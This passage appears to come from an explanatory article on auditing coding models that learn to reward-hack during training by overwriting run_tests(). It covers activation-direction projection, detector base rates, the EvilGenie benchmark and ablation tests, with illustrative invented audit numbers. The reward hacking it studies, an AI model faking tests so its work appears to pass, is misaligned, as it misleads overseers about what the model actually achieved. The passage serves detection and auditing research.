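They then trained on 992 easier problems, where the model's starting performance was 49%. Only six of the ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs to 800 steps barely changed the hack rates, so the other four were probably not just slow to find the loophole.

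The timing depends partly on luck. At the starting rate of 0.09%, with 256 answers in each step, a hack or an attempt turns up about once every four steps. Deng and colleagues found that hacking can take over sooner when the model writes more answers to each problem, which gives it more chances to find the loophole. Even five runs may be too few to estimate the timing reliably. When the problems most prone to hacking came last, the median onset of five runs differed from that of another five by 45% on average.

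One run of each kind is therefore a poor basis for an audit. Adding more hackable runs doesn't remove the need for clean ones, because all ten runs on the hard problems learned the hack. Comparing only those runs would put the hack in the shared part of the behavioural change.

### Splitting the change

The audit results from here on are invented. Suppose an auditor does several clean training runs and several hackable ones from the same base model. The auditor gives every model the same programs to read, some written by clean models and some by hackable ones, and measures how far each model's average activation at one layer has moved from the base model's. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method.

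The first few clean runs all change the activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A hackable run changes them by (5, 5). Its movement along the clean direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so

*shared part = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)*

*remainder = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)*

The remainder has length 1. The squared length of the whole change is 50, so the remainder accounts for only 2% of it.

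The auditor applies the same calculation to a held-out clean run, which was not used to find the clean direction. This run changes the activations by (6, 8.5). They move 10.4 along the clean direction, so the shared part is (6.24, 8.32) and the remainder is (−0.24, 0.18), with length 0.3.

Projection handles unequal learning better than subtraction, which assumes that both runs learned the real task equally well. Subtracting this clean run from the hackable one gives (−1, −3.5), and 87% of that difference's squared length lies along the clean direction, so the difference would mostly show that the hackable run had moved less far in that direction. Projection leaves this shortfall out of the remainder, but it assumes that the hack doesn't lie along the clean direction. Any component of the hack that does ends up in the shared part.

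### Comparing the remainder with clean runs

The remainder is a small share of the change, but it may still be important. To judge this, the auditor needs to know how large a remainder clean training leaves by chance. The auditor needs to measure that on clean runs that weren't used to set the direction, because the direction was chosen to fit the runs that were, and their remainders will tend to be too small.

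A single held-out run isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how much the remainder varies between clean runs. If four more held-out clean runs left remainders of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the hackable run's remainder of 1 would be twice the largest clean one. If they left 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4, a remainder of 1 would be unremarkable. The first held-out run's remainder of 0.3 is compatible with either set.

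If the loophole made no difference, every run would be equally likely to have the largest remainder. A hackable run would then have a larger remainder than a single held-out clean run half the time. The table shows the probability that every hackable run would have a larger remainder than every held-out clean run by chance.

| Hackable runs | Held-out clean runs | Chance by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
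| 1 | 19 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 252 |

Repeating both kinds of run requires far fewer runs than comparing one hackable run with many clean ones. Three hackable and three clean runs give the same assurance as one hackable and 19 clean runs, with 6 runs instead of 20. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a run took about 8 to 12 hours on one H200 graphics processor, so five of each kind would take about 80 to 120 hours, plus the time for the clean runs that set the direction.

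With only two numbers, every remainder must lie on the same line. In a real model, the remainders could point in thousands of directions. The auditor should therefore also check that those from the hackable runs point roughly the same way, because otherwise there is no single direction to test.

Suppose the five hackable runs agree on (0.8, −0.6) and all their remainders are longer than those of the five held-out clean runs. This is good evidence that the hackable environment changed the models in a consistent way. It doesn't yet show that the change is the hack, since the extra sentence in the prompt could have caused the change.

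### Scoring answers and reviewing flags

The auditor can now score each answer, or rollout, by how far its activations have moved along the remainder:

*score = change in activations · (0.8, −0.6)*

An answer with a change of (6, 4) scores 4.8 − 2.4 = 2.4, and one with a change of (4, 6) scores 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4. The auditor sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of honest answers exceed. Of the hacks labelled using the real tests, 90% score above this threshold.

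The share of flags that are correct still depends on the hack rate. Suppose the auditor scores 10,000 answers from early in training, when 1% are hacks. The detector flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 other answers. Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or about 15%, are hacks.

| Hack rate | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
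| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 79% | 7,110 | 105 | 99% |

The top row uses the rate of hacks and attempts before training, and the bottom row uses the hack rate of the trained model.

At a hack rate of 1%, a flag should lead to a review before any penalty or verdict. The flags are still useful for finding an unknown hack. A random sample of 20 flagged answers has about a 96% chance of containing at least one real hack, compared with 18% for 20 answers chosen at random from the whole set. Once a reviewer has seen one answer that overwrites run_tests(), a short script can find the others.

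A second check can also shorten the list. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, uses hidden tests, a language-model judge and a search for edited test files, and compares them with human review. It creates the hidden set by removing a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. If a second check also caught 90% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, requiring both checks to flag an answer would leave 81 hacks and about 25 false alarms, so about 77% of flags would be real. This assumes the checks make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both tend to misclassify the same unusual programs.

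Reviewing only flagged answers can't show how many hacks the detector missed. In this example, it missed 10 hacks among 9,415 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 200 unflagged answers would probably include none of them. The 90% detection rate therefore comes from the labelled hacks, and the rate could be much lower for a different kind of hack.

### Removing the direction

The auditor next removes the direction while the model writes, an intervention that can also help to label a component. Wu and Tang removed only the positive part of each activation along their shortcut direction, which leaves activations on the other side unchanged. Like them, the auditor should measure hacking with the loophole open and coding skill with it closed, so that fake tests can't inflate the skill score.

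The auditor should also count every answer that overwrites the tests, so that failed attempts to cheat don't look like an improvement.

Here are three possible results, again with invented numbers:

| Result | Answers that overwrite the tests | Problems solved with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 90% | 15% |
| Hacking falls and skill holds | 10% | 15% |
| Both fall | 10% | 2% |
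| Neither changes | 89% | 15% |

If hacking falls and skill holds steady, the direction probably contributes to the hack and matters little for honest programming, as long as random directions don't have the same effect. Meek and colleagues got a similar result when they capped activations along their contrast direction. The auditor can reasonably describe the component as part of the hack. This doesn't clear the model for release, because the model still overwrites the tests in 10% of answers and might exploit other loopholes.

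If hacking and skill both fall, the auditor can't call the component specific to hacking. The direction may carry something that fake tests and honest solutions both need, or removing it may have damaged the model so that it can no longer write working Python of any kind, including fake tests. The auditor should check whether the answers still compile and try removing only part of the direction. If a weaker intervention reduces hacking without reducing skill, the evidence supports calling the component specific to hacking.

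If neither changes, the direction may accompany the hack without causing it, or the model may have compensated for its removal. The auditor should withdraw the claim that this component causes the hack, but can keep using it as a detector if review confirms enough of the cases it flags. The model still fails the audit, because the real tests have shown that it hacks.

### When no clean run exists

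Often nobody knows which loophole to close, or retraining the model costs too much. The easiest substitute for a clean run is then a checkpoint from before hacking became common. Comparing against it has the same drawbacks as comparing against the base model, because the difference includes honest learning as well as the hack, and any hacking already present in the checkpoint is treated as normal.

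Runs that turned out differently under other seeds could make a better reference. On Wong and colleagues' easier problems, six runs hacked and four did not, although all ten had the same reward and the same sentence in the prompt. An auditor who noticed that the runs fell into two groups could compare the groups without knowing what the hack was. The four runs might still contain some hacks, since Wong and colleagues count a run as non-hacking if its correct answers outnumber its hacks. On the hard problems, there would be no second group to compare.

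Without either substitute, the auditor can still run stricter tests and read a random sample of answers. This can confirm hacks, but the auditor can't say that a component of the change is specific to the loophole. If the sample contains no hacks, the verdict should be "unresolved", not "clean". If 1% of a model's answers were hacks, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time.
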